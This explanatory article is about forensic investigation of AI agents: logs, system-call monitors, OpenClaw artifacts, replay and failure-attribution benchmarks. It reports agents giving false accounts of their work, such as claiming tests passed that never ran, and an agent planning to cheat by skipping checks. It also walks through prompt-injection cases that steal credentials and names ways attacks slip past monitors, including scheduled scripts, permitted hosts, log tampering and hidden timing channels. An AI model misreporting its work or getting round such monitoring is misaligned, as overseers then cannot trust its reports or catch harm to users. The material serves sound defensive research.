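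An agent can leave two accounts of its work, and they deserve different degrees of trust. The model writes the closing report to the user, while the software around the model records each tool call in the action log as it happens.

An agent's report on its work is a much weaker record than the log of its actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in 5,115 coding sessions by real developers. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Reports have to be short, and the median report made four claims, while the median session had 59 actions. But some claims matched no action in the log. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log contained no such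 command.

These errors may be systematic. When an agent had departed from its stated plan, the steps it reported tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done. This is worse for an investigator than random error, because the report is least reliable about the departures the investigator is looking for.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) of 435 reports checked by hand. In a separate analysis of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated success. In one case, the agent said that its change ensured certain database tables would exist, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. Both analyses used sessions from the same public collection, so the samples aren't independent. An unsupported claim may also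 still be true. The researchers could check these reports only because a separate log existed.

The action log is more reliable, but it omits what the tool calls trigger and can sometimes be tampered with. If the software stores the log in a folder the user can edit, a malicious script running with the user's permissions can alter the log.

A record made by the operating system largely avoids both problems. It includes the files the script opens and the connections it makes, whether or not the agent reports them, and ordinary programs can't normally switch it off. But AgentSpy's recorder runs inside the same virtual machine as the agent, and AgentSpy copies the results out only after the run ends. An attacker who gained full control of that machine could presumably alter them first. Sending the records to another machine as they are made, as Rain does, would give the attacker much less time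 to do this.

### The same sessions in both records

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that the AgentSpy test lacks. The researchers recorded 4,047 agent sessions, with and without attacks. The attacks came from tampered tools, from text that the agent read, and sometimes from the user's own request, so the sessions cover misused as well as subverted agents. For each session, the researchers kept the transcript, the list of tools offered to the agent, and the system calls. The transcript includes the user's prompt, the model's messages, and every tool call with its result, so it combines an action log with much of a model-level trace.

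They then tested ten detectors on the transcript and tool list alone, on the system calls alone, and on both together. The scores below are averages over the ten detectors. A score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen session without an attack, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Type of attack | Transcript and tool list | System calls | Both |
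|---|---|---|---|
| Copying credentials into a log file | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tampering with audit logs (only 11 attacks) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Planting instructions in retrieved documents | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

In the first row, a tampered tool copied credentials into a log file. Neither the reading nor the copying appeared in the transcript, so detectors with only the transcript did little better than guessing. In the fourth row, an attacker planted instructions in a document that the agent retrieved. The attack affected only text, and the system calls looked much like those of any other session. Only detectors with the combined records scored above 0.75 on all 12 types of attack in the study.

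The results probably overstate the advantage of system calls over transcripts somewhat. A session counted as an attack only if a predefined sign of its effect appeared in the recorded data. For 70 of the 141 attack designs, that sign was in the system calls alone. King and colleagues partly checked for this by rescoring 239 attacks whose main sign was in the transcript or tool list, or in both kinds of record. Five of the seven trained detectors still did better with system calls than with the transcript on types of attack absent from their training data. The detectors also received the two records in different forms. Four of the ten detectors used only numerical summaries, such as the number of tool calls or the length of the prompt, and some of these summaries may describe a transcript poorly.

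More data sometimes made a detector worse. A version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained for this task scored 0.92 on unfamiliar attack types when it had only system calls, and 0.79 when it also had the agent's transcript. By Blackwell's argument, extra data can't make the best possible test worse, because that test could ignore the transcript, but the trained model evidently didn't learn to do so when it should have.

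The choice of rules also matters. Falco's default rules, which suit servers, scored only 0.57 on the same system calls. AgentSpy also used Falco, but with rules written for agents, and caught four of the five attacks in its test. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but an operator who runs a standard monitoring product with its default rules shouldn't expect AgentSpy's results.

Some attacks left no sign in either the transcript or the system calls. King and colleagues list three kinds: a tool that returns false content, messages hidden in the timing of calls, and messages hidden in blank spaces. If a tampered tool reports a wrong exchange rate, for instance, the transcript contains a plausible number and the system calls are normal. An investigator would need a separate source for the correct rate.

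### What system calls can't show

A system-level trace has large gaps too. It doesn't record why the agent acted, whether the user wanted the action, or what happened at the other end of a connection.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, give the example of a deleted file. The agent may have deleted it because the user asked, or because a poisoned document misled the model. The system call is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the investigator needs the prompt and the documents the model had read. The model's written reasoning may also help, though it is another account the model writes.

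Even a complete record of the model's input may not show whether an action was authorized. In the benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues, a skill for editing presentations includes an instruction to upload a copy of each edited file to a "central server". The upload is correct in one version of the test, where the agent's instructions state that the organization has approved these backups, but a violation in another, where the instructions forbid transfers to unapproved destinations. The system calls would be identical in both versions, apart from chance differences between runs. The benchmark treats the case as ambiguous when the instructions include neither policy.

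AgentSpy checks connections against a list of permitted hosts, so someone has to decide in advance which hosts the task needs. An alert shows that a connection went to a host that was not on the list, but the investigator still has to find out whether the list was right. If the list includes a code-hosting site that the task needs, an attacker can send stolen files to an account on that site without triggering the network rule. Only a separate rule about the files themselves could then raise an alert.

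The trace also stops at the network connection, so it doesn't record what a cloud service did with a request. The action log may be more useful here because it contains the call's arguments and the service's reply, but the investigator still needs the provider's log to confirm them.

### AgentSight: linking system calls to model messages

Having both kinds of record doesn't help much unless the investigator can match them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that collects them together without changing the agent's software. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Some of these programs watch for new processes, opened files and network connections. Others attach to the agent's encryption library, where they can copy messages to the model just before encryption and replies just after decryption.

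AgentSight then links each reply to the system events that followed it, using three clues:

1. The event came from the agent's process or from one of its descendants.
2. The event happened soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. The event's arguments match something in the reply, such as a file name, web address or command.

A second language model reads the linked record and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task. In one test, the user asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. But this was a single staged case, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight links an event to the wrong reply or flags a harmless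 run.

They measured an overhead of 0.4% to 4.9% on three programming tasks, averaging 2.9%, with three runs per condition. In *AgentLoupe*, a separate team (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on similar tasks with five runs each and found 1.7% to 4.5%, again averaging 2.9%. Both results make a large slowdown unlikely, but three or five runs can't establish a difference of a few per cent, because an agent's running time can vary widely from one run to the next, as Bühler and colleagues found.

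AgentSight's clues work best when the effect follows the reply quickly and comes from a process that the agent started. An attacker can avoid both conditions. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. The system's scheduler then starts the script, possibly long after the agent has closed. AgentSight follows only the agent's own process and its descendants, so it would miss the script's later connection to the attacker. This is an inference from AgentSight's design, as Bao and colleagues haven't published a side-by-side test.

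Their own tool, AgentLoupe, attaches a label to each exchange with the model and passes it along with the data. When the agent writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs it. In their test, the label linked the scheduled script's connection to the exchange in which the agent had written the script. It also worked across sessions, when an agent followed a malicious instruction left in a file during another session.

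Such labels can cause dependency explosion, because a shared settings file could soon connect most of the machine to one exchange. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how many false links remain or how many real ones the tool misses. The tool increased running times by 4.5% to 8.0%.

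The label also identifies only the exchange as a whole. It can show which reply led the agent to write the script, and the stored messages show what the model had been given by then. But if the prompt contained a user's request, a skill and three web pages, the investigator still has to read them and judge which one the model was following.

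## What a forensic examination of OpenClaw recovered

An investigator can judge which text an agent was following only if the agent's software kept a copy of that text. OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant, is one of the few agents whose records researchers have examined closely. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and by mid-2026 OpenClaw reported 4.5 million new assistants a week. Users run it on their own computer or a rented server and message it through apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp. A central program, the gateway, passes each request to a language model, usually on an outside provider's servers, and carries out the actions the model chooses. The agent can send email, control a browser, run commands and do scheduled jobs while the user is away.

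Jan Gruber and Jan-Niclas Hilgert examined OpenClaw in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, which is, to their knowledge, the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They asked what an investigator could recover from the disk after it had run.

### Comparing the disk before and after each action

Gruber and Hilgert read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it stores data. They then installed a February 2026 version on a Linux virtual machine. They performed one action at a time, such as setting up the agent, sending it a text or voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a sub-agent, and saved an image of the whole disk after each one. A program compared each image with the previous one and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. They filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened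 the remaining files and checked their contents against what they had entered.

The researchers knew what had happened, so they could be fairly sure which action caused each change. But they didn't examine the computer's memory or network traffic, or test how long the traces last. The actions they describe were ordinary ones, not attacks. The study therefore shows what evidence an investigator would have, but not how often an investigation would succeed.

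### Five groups of artifacts

Most of the evidence was in a hidden folder called .openclaw in the user's home folder. Gruber and Hilgert sort it into five groups, each with a nickname:

- **Reasoning and cognition ("the brain").** An example is a passage of written reasoning in which the model explains why it chose a tool.
- **Identity and configuration ("the DNA").** The file SOUL.md, for instance, describes the agent's personality and safety limits.
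- **Knowledge and recall ("the memory").** This includes a daily notes file, which the agent updates when the user asks it to remember something.
- **Communication ("the ears and mouth").** A stored Telegram message, for example, comes with the sender's name, account number and the time.
- **Actions and effects ("the hands").** This group includes each tool call and its result, and the history of scheduled jobs.

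The session transcript was the richest single artifact. It belongs to several groups because it contains messages, reasoning and tool calls. When a user deleted a session, OpenClaw only renamed the transcript and removed it from an index, so an investigator could still read it.

A separate runtime log recorded when each tool call started and ended. If a call was in this log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deleted log files older than 24 hours, so an investigator had to check quickly.

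Other agents may leave much less. Gruber and Hilgert compared their five groups with published lists of artifacts from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents, and from the ChatGPT mobile app. Every AI-specific artifact fitted one of the groups, but the reasoning and action groups were almost empty for both products. The ChatGPT app wasn't an agent. AutoGen's developers had been phasing out its runtime logging, and the researchers who listed its artifacts hadn't looked for reasoning or structured records of actions.

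### What the artifacts can answer

The table matches the study's main questions with the artifacts in the February 2026 version.

| Question | Where to look | What an investigator can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran, and with what settings? | Configuration file and its backups; model changes in the transcript | Exact settings at every moment between backups |
| Which tools could the agent use? | Session data; lists of tools in the runtime log | The full tool descriptions the model received |
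| What did the agent know? | Memory files; files the agent read or wrote, as copied in the transcript | The exact text the model received; edits made outside the agent |
| Who asked for what? | User messages in the transcript | Sender details, on channels that don't supply them |
| What did the agent do? | Tool calls and results in the transcript | What a script did, beyond its output |
| Did it act without a request? | Scheduled jobs and their history; sub-agent records | Some sub-agent records, which OpenClaw deleted an hour after creation by default |
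| Why did it act? | Written reasoning; the order of messages and calls | The model's full reasoning; a single certain explanation |

The missing prompts are the most serious gap for an investigator who suspects prompt injection. OpenClaw assembles a new prompt for each request to the model from its instructions, memory files and the conversation so far, but the version in the study didn't save these prompts. The transcript partly makes up for this. If the agent in the stolen-key example had opened the doctored checklist with its file-reading tool, the transcript would contain the attacker's line even if the attacker had later restored the original file. If the software had inserted the file directly into the prompt, the line could be lost.

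OpenClaw has since closed much of this gap. *Trajectory bundles*, a page of its current documentation, describes a recorder that is on by default and saves the assembled text, the tool definitions, and each tool call with its result. The recorder deletes runs after 14 days and keeps roughly the latest 10 megabytes of each session, so the log of a long session could lose the web page that started an attack and keep only records of the damage that followed. It also shortens very long passages, which could remove an instruction buried deep in a document.

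Newer versions of OpenClaw keep transcripts in a database, so the study's file locations apply mainly to older installations. Users can also choose an "incognito" mode that writes no normal transcript to disk, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

OpenClaw's *Audit history* describes a second, much less detailed record, a ledger of which tools ran, when, and how each call ended, without arguments or results. For the stolen-key run, it would show that a command had finished successfully, but not the script's name. According to the documentation, a missing row doesn't prove that no tool ran, since a crash or a full queue can lose entries.

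### Telling a misused agent from a subverted one

The same tool call can result from the user's request or from inserted text, as with the deleted file that Li and colleagues describe. If an agent emails a customer list to an outside address, the user may have asked it to, or may have asked only for a summary of a web page that contained hidden instructions to send the list.

*AgentSentry* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, argues that screening the outside material isn't enough to determine which of these happened. The order of events isn't enough either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence in agents, points out that a simple log may show that the agent retrieved a page and then called an email tool, but not whether the recipient or the message came from the page, the user or the model.

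*AttriGuard* (2026) suggests testing whether the user's task would still justify an action if the agent took only facts from retrieved material and ignored any instructions in it. In normal work, the user's instruction is the main cause of an action and retrieved material only supplies information, whereas in an injection attack the retrieved material becomes a decisive cause. If the user says "email the organiser listed on this page", sending the email passes the test, even though the address came from the page. If the user asks for a summary of a page and the agent sends out the customer list, that action fails.

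An investigator with a full transcript can apply this test by working backwards from the harmful call. In the stolen-key example, the order to run the script came from the checklist, and checking a bibliography doesn't require the script, which points to subversion. If the user had asked the agent to run the script and keep quiet about it, the same call would point to misuse.

*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) automates a similar search by scoring how strongly each earlier part of a run influenced an action. In one demonstration, a user asked an agent to read an email about a project, and the email contained an attacker's instruction to send private address data to an outsider. The method scored the email body highest and, within it, the sentence with that instruction. One case with such an obvious instruction is weak evidence about subtler attacks. *AgentTracer* (2026) aims to recover the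 whole sequence of malicious calls while leaving out legitimate ones. It needs the user's requests, the written reasoning and the tool records, and assumes that the attacker can't alter any of them.

When an OpenClaw agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels the parent's instructions as coming from the "user". An investigator who reads only that transcript could blame a person for an instruction that a model wrote. An attacker's instruction may also have been in a memory file since an earlier session, in which case the investigator has to search older transcripts for its origin.

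A dishonest user can also fake subversion. Someone who wanted to steal a colleague's keys could write the doctored checklist, give it to the agent and claim to be a victim. The transcript might look exactly like one from a real attack, so the investigator would need evidence from outside the agent, such as the checklist's editing history or the site that supplied the skill.

What the user saw is also relevant to intent. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer and hides the tool calls, so a user may not know that a script ran. The hidden calls remain in the transcript, but an investigator shouldn't assume that the user saw them.

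Gruber and Hilgert propose classifying each action as directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. This scale of autonomy is useful, but it has no separate category for actions that follow an attacker's written instructions, so anyone investigating a subverted agent would have to add one.

### Written reasoning as evidence

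An agent's written reasoning can show why it took an action when the action alone does not. If the agent wrote "the checklist says to refresh the cache first" before running the script, the investigator would know to examine the checklist. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. Michelet, Schneider and colleagues (2026), whose work Gruber and Hilgert cite, found that access to a model's full reasoning helped people interpret and check its answers on forensic tasks.

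OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider returns, so the provider decides how much of this evidence an investigator gets. Gruber and Hilgert found that some models returned their full reasoning as readable text. Providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini returned summaries, along with encrypted data that an investigator can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they had no full version to compare them with. They describe recovering reasoning from the encrypted data as an unsolved problem.

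Even the full text may omit what drove an action, and Gruber and Hilgert cite two 2025 papers on this problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found misleading reasoning even without planted hints. For example, some models answered "yes" both when asked if X was larger than Y and when asked if Y was larger than X, and gave a plausible argument each time. These experiments mostly used questions with short answers, so they don't show how often an agent's reasoning would omit an injected instruction.

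Ezell and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model during training for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. Reasoning that shows no sign of an attack is therefore weak evidence that no attack took place.

An explicit mention of the attacker's text is more useful because the investigator can check it against the stored prompt. If the agent wrote that it was following the checklist, the checklist should contain the instruction. But an attacker could tell the agent to write that the user had approved the action, so the investigator should also check any such statement against the user's messages. AttriGuard's warning that plausibility is an easily manipulated guide to causes applies here.

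### Why the same request can leave different traces

Gruber and Hilgert couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically in every run, even when they fixed everything they could control. When asked for a reminder, the agent might create a scheduled job or edit HEARTBEAT.md, a file of tasks that it checks periodically. An investigator who finds no scheduled job can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder.

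The agent's reasoning, choice of tools and own notes varied between runs because models normally choose their words partly at random, the text they receive changes as memory files grow, and outside services return different results at different times. Configuration files, stored credentials and folder layouts stayed the same.

A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely next word, but *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that replies from a provider's servers can still vary. One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, so the differences are slight, but they still occur.

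Providers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of these calculations. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model produces and all the text that follows. In the paper's tests, a model running locally with a fixed random seed and one request at a time replayed exactly. An OpenClaw user with this setup could test an explanation much more precisely than a user who relies on a provider.

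### What it takes to replay an agent run

As with Rain, an investigator can re-run the agent's software on saved model replies and tool results, without querying the model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that identifies each request by its hash and returns the saved response. Its strict mode detects code that depends on something the log doesn't control, such as the current time.

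Investigating why the model gave a reply requires querying it again. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, does not guarantee exact replay for models on a provider's servers, because those models change over time. It treats a prompt repeated a month later as a new experiment. *Causal Agent Replay* likewise reports how often the repeated action matches the original.

Repeated queries can still help establish a cause. In an invented example, an investigator restores the text that the model received just before it ran sync_cache.sh. The investigator queries the same model 100 times with the attacker's line and 100 times without it. The agent runs the script in 90 of the first set and 30 of the second. If these rates are accurate and the conditions match the original run, the probability that the script would not have run without the line is at least

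*(0.90 − 0.30) / 0.90 = 0.67.*

The calculation works because at most 30 of the 90 runs could have ended the same way without the line. The evidence would be much stronger if the second set had no script runs. Wang and colleagues used the same basic comparison when they rebuilt incidents with and without a suspected cause.

For both kinds of replay, an operator would need to save:

- the complete text of each request to the model, including system instructions, tool definitions and retrieved content;
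- each reply from the model and each tool result;
- the exact model version, its settings and any random seed;
- the agent's code, configuration, memory and document stores as they were at the time;
- outside inputs to the code, such as the time and random numbers.

Querying the model again also requires the original version, which the provider may have changed or retired. Some recorders deliberately leave information out. *Chronicle* (2026) describes an agent-testing replay tool that removes sensitive values before saving a recording. OpenClaw's recorder cleans tool arguments and shortens long text, so its records are better suited to reading than to exact replay.

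### Which records test which causes

Investigators can know that an attacker's text triggered an action without knowing why the attack worked. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three types. System factors, such as the agent's training or a missing filter, come from how developers built it. Contextual factors include the user's task, the available tools and any injected text. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes observable behaviour and doesn't assume that agents think like people.

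One incident can have all three types of cause. In the stolen-key example, the doctored checklist is a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to question an unnecessary script is a cognitive error. If the software gave skill files the same authority as the user's request, that would be a system factor. The table summarises which records the researchers consider useful for testing each type.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
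|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts and retrieved content | No | Yes | No |
| Logs from the software around the model | Yes | No | No |
| System documentation and change logs | Yes | No | No |
| Information about tools | No | Yes | No |
| Written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model replies and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are judgments, not results from a test on past investigations. They mark whether a record is relevant, not whether it is enough to establish the cause. For example, an action log is relevant to all three types of cause, but the same harmful action may be compatible with each of them.

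EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, shows how this limits an investigation. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public accounts that Copilot's safeguards had failed to stop the malicious input and the harmful output, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. They would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning to find out. They would also need the change logs to judge whether Microsoft's fix dealt with the cause.

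### Full, partial and input-output access

Investigators of an incident often hold different records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. An investigator with full access has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data. Partial access covers records from the deployed system, such as prompts, logs, tool calls and document stores. With input-output access, the investigator can see only the system's inputs and outputs.

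They illustrate the difference with an invented case in which a financial firm uses another company's model in an assistant for its clients. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Full | Links the behaviour to poisoned examples in the training data | High |
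| Financial firm | Partial | A suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Input-output | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause could be in the model or its inputs | Low |

The provider has also updated the model since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable record of the exact model, configuration and retrieved material behind a particular output. Without this record, the regulator may be testing a different system from the one that caused the harm.

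The confidence ratings depend partly on the cause chosen for the example. Poisoned training data is easiest to find with access to that data, although the methods for linking it to behaviour are approximate. If a malicious web page had caused the transaction, the firm's stored prompts would probably be better evidence than the model's weights, which wouldn't contain the page. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recognise that real access is often more fragmented than their three levels.

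They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. Weights and training data can last for years, but the text assembled for a model is usually lost after the request unless someone saves it. The owner of a suspect OpenClaw agent should therefore copy its recorded prompts and retrieved content before continued use pushes them out of the log.

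## Finding the decisive step in a long log

Agents that fix software problems often take more than 40 steps, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026). The log of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read), about as much text as a novel, and most of it is irrelevant to any given failure. Language models can read such logs quickly, so researchers have tested how reliably they find the step where a run went wrong.

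### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs from runs in which a team of agents failed to answer a question. Software assembled 126 of the 127 teams. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-built system whose lead agent directs others that browse the web and read files. A model reads each log and must identify the agent responsible for the failure and the exact step of its decisive error.

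An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Write *Z(τ)* = 1 if the run *τ* failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let *τₜ* be the same run with a correct action at step *t* and suitable actions from then on. The decisive step is the earliest one for which

*Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0.*

A log contains only *τ*, so three experts had to judge what would have happened in *τₜ*. They spent 84 hours on the 184 logs, just under half an hour per log, and at first felt unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

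The main tests used the model GPT-4o and compared three ways of reading:

- **Whole log.** The model reads everything and then answers.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the steps in order and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, reads that half again, and repeats this until one step is left.

The table shows the results for the Magentic-One logs, including a combined method.

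| Method | Right agent | Right step | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 57.0% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| Binary search | 44.0% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| Step by step | 36.0% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
| Whole log to choose the agent, then step by step through its actions | 57.0% | 12.3% | 149,177 |
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | None |

Across both groups of logs, the best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the decisive step was right 14.2% of the time. A model given the whole log can follow the consequences of each agent's work, but it tends to lose track of individual steps. If it stops reading at the first apparent mistake, it can't tell whether the agents later recovered.

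Most of the difference in cost comes from how many tokens each method reads. For a log of *L* tokens, binary search reads *L + L/2 + L/4 + …*, or about 2*L*, and its measured cost was 2.03 times that of reading the whole log once. Step-by-step reading costs more if each request repeats the earlier steps, because judging the tenth step then means reading ten steps.

Scores for naming the agent at fault look better than they are because there are few agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that an average log involves only 3.6 agents in the automatically assembled teams and 5.7 in Magentic-One. In its tests, GPT-4o reading whole Magentic-One logs named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. An investigator who learns only that the web-browsing agent was at fault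 still has to read everything that agent did.

Accuracy also fell as the logs grew. For runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

### Results in 2026

GPT-4o's scores are now out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the 2025 methods with newer models and compared them with later methods, including its own. These are the results with GLM-5.2 on all 184 logs.

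| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| AgentRx | 59.8% | 38.6% | 67.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA first works out which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces the causes and effects of their errors, and looks for the correction that would have made the run succeed. In one log, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. The browsing agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* at step 16, and the team reported five films instead of six at step 19. DeFA identified step 16 as the decisive step, as the experts had.

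*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports nearly the same accuracy, 72.3% for agents and 50.0% for steps, with a method that filters the log before a model reads it. These figures pool two groups of logs between which accuracy differs greatly. *ReCast* (2026), which describes a trained step-ranking method, reports 45.4% for the automatically assembled teams and 33.3% for Magentic-One, whose logs are longer.

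The newer methods lose almost all of their advantage if an investigator needs only to find the right part of the log. With GLM-5.2, reading the whole log once came within three steps of the error in 68.5% of cases, compared with 71.7% for DeFA. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log once did better than DeFA, at 72.8% compared with 69.0%.

Higher scores on other benchmarks can be misleading. DeFA found 80.3% of the faulty steps in 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose developers insert an error into each run at a known step. But reading the whole log once found 69.7%, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identified cues in Who&When Pro that can give the answer away. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a set of retail tasks in which always naming the last step is right 96% of the time.

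Models still struggle to find the decisive step in a long log. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best score was 63.2% on short scientific runs and 26.8% on long software runs. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible explanations and that benchmarks with a single right answer understate what models can do.

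### AgentRx: checking each step against rules

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) targets a slightly different step, the first failure from which the agents never recover. This can change which step is chosen. In one Who&When log, the benchmark's experts marked an error that the lead agent overcame by handing the job to another agent. The run became unrecoverable only after a later mistake about a file.

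AgentRx has a language model write rules that a correct run should satisfy, based on the tools, any written policy and the run so far. For example, if an agent says a shop has 11 T-shirt options, one rule checks that number by counting the options in the shop's reply. AgentRx checks each step against the relevant rules and lists the violations with the evidence. A model then reads the log and this list and picks the critical step.

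The researchers labelled 170 failed runs by hand, which took 20 to 24 minutes per run. The table compares AgentRx with GPT-5 reading the same logs without the list of violations.

| Runs | Number | Median steps | Mean tokens | Model alone, right step | AgentRx, right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 6,415 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixed tasks from two earlier benchmarks | 45 | 10 | 5,837 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
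| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 4,889 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 16,484 | 32.6% | 36.4% |

The 82.5% is less impressive than it looks, because a three-step run has few wrong steps to choose from. Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over earlier work, but their baseline is an adapted version of the Who&When method. AgentRx improved on the same model without it by 2 to 13 percentage points. The table shows the best of several AgentRx configurations for each group.

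Some of AgentRx's errors would matter in a forensic investigation. In one run, the lead agent had not downloaded a PDF but planned the rest of the work as if it had. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agents much later, at step 51. The violation at that step was real, but it was a consequence of the earlier error. An investigator who starts from visible damage can also mistake a consequence for the cause.

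### From failures to attacks

Nearly all these logs record failures that involved no attacker, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would find a compromise. In the stolen-key example, the agent completed the bibliography check, so *Z(τ)* is 0 and, by the benchmark's definition, the log has no decisive step.

An investigator could set *Z* to 1 whenever a key leaves the machine. The decisive step would then be the call that ran sync_cache.sh, but the attack entered through the checklist. A benchmark that scores only agents' mistakes gives no credit for finding that entry point. A misused agent may make no mistake, because it does what the user wants. Attackers also try to make harmful steps look routine, which doesn't happen with ordinary errors.

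In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) describe an attack in which a research assistant called GPT-Researcher produced a report with false information. Using the action log, an investigator could rule out tampered web pages and invention by the model, leaving a poisoned document in the user's collection as the remaining explanation. But the log didn't show which function call in the program had brought that document in. The program contained 1,895 calls that might have introduced outside content, and clues from the log reduced these only to 1,518. Checking each by hand would have taken hours.

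Origin, a tool by Cai and colleagues, analyses a program's source code and groups it by the kind of information it handles, so an analyst can ask for the code that reads stored documents. In all eight attack cases, across five applications, analysts using Origin narrowed the candidates to the one correct call. Origin works for applications whose code fixes the order of operations. Cai and colleagues exclude agents like OpenClaw, in which the model decides what to do next.

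Finding the right function call doesn't show which of hundreds of files was poisoned unless the program logged the call's arguments. Cai and colleagues therefore also use the result to tell developers where to add a log entry. One entry with the file's name, written just before the call, would have identified the poisoned file.

### How a summary can lose the decisive argument

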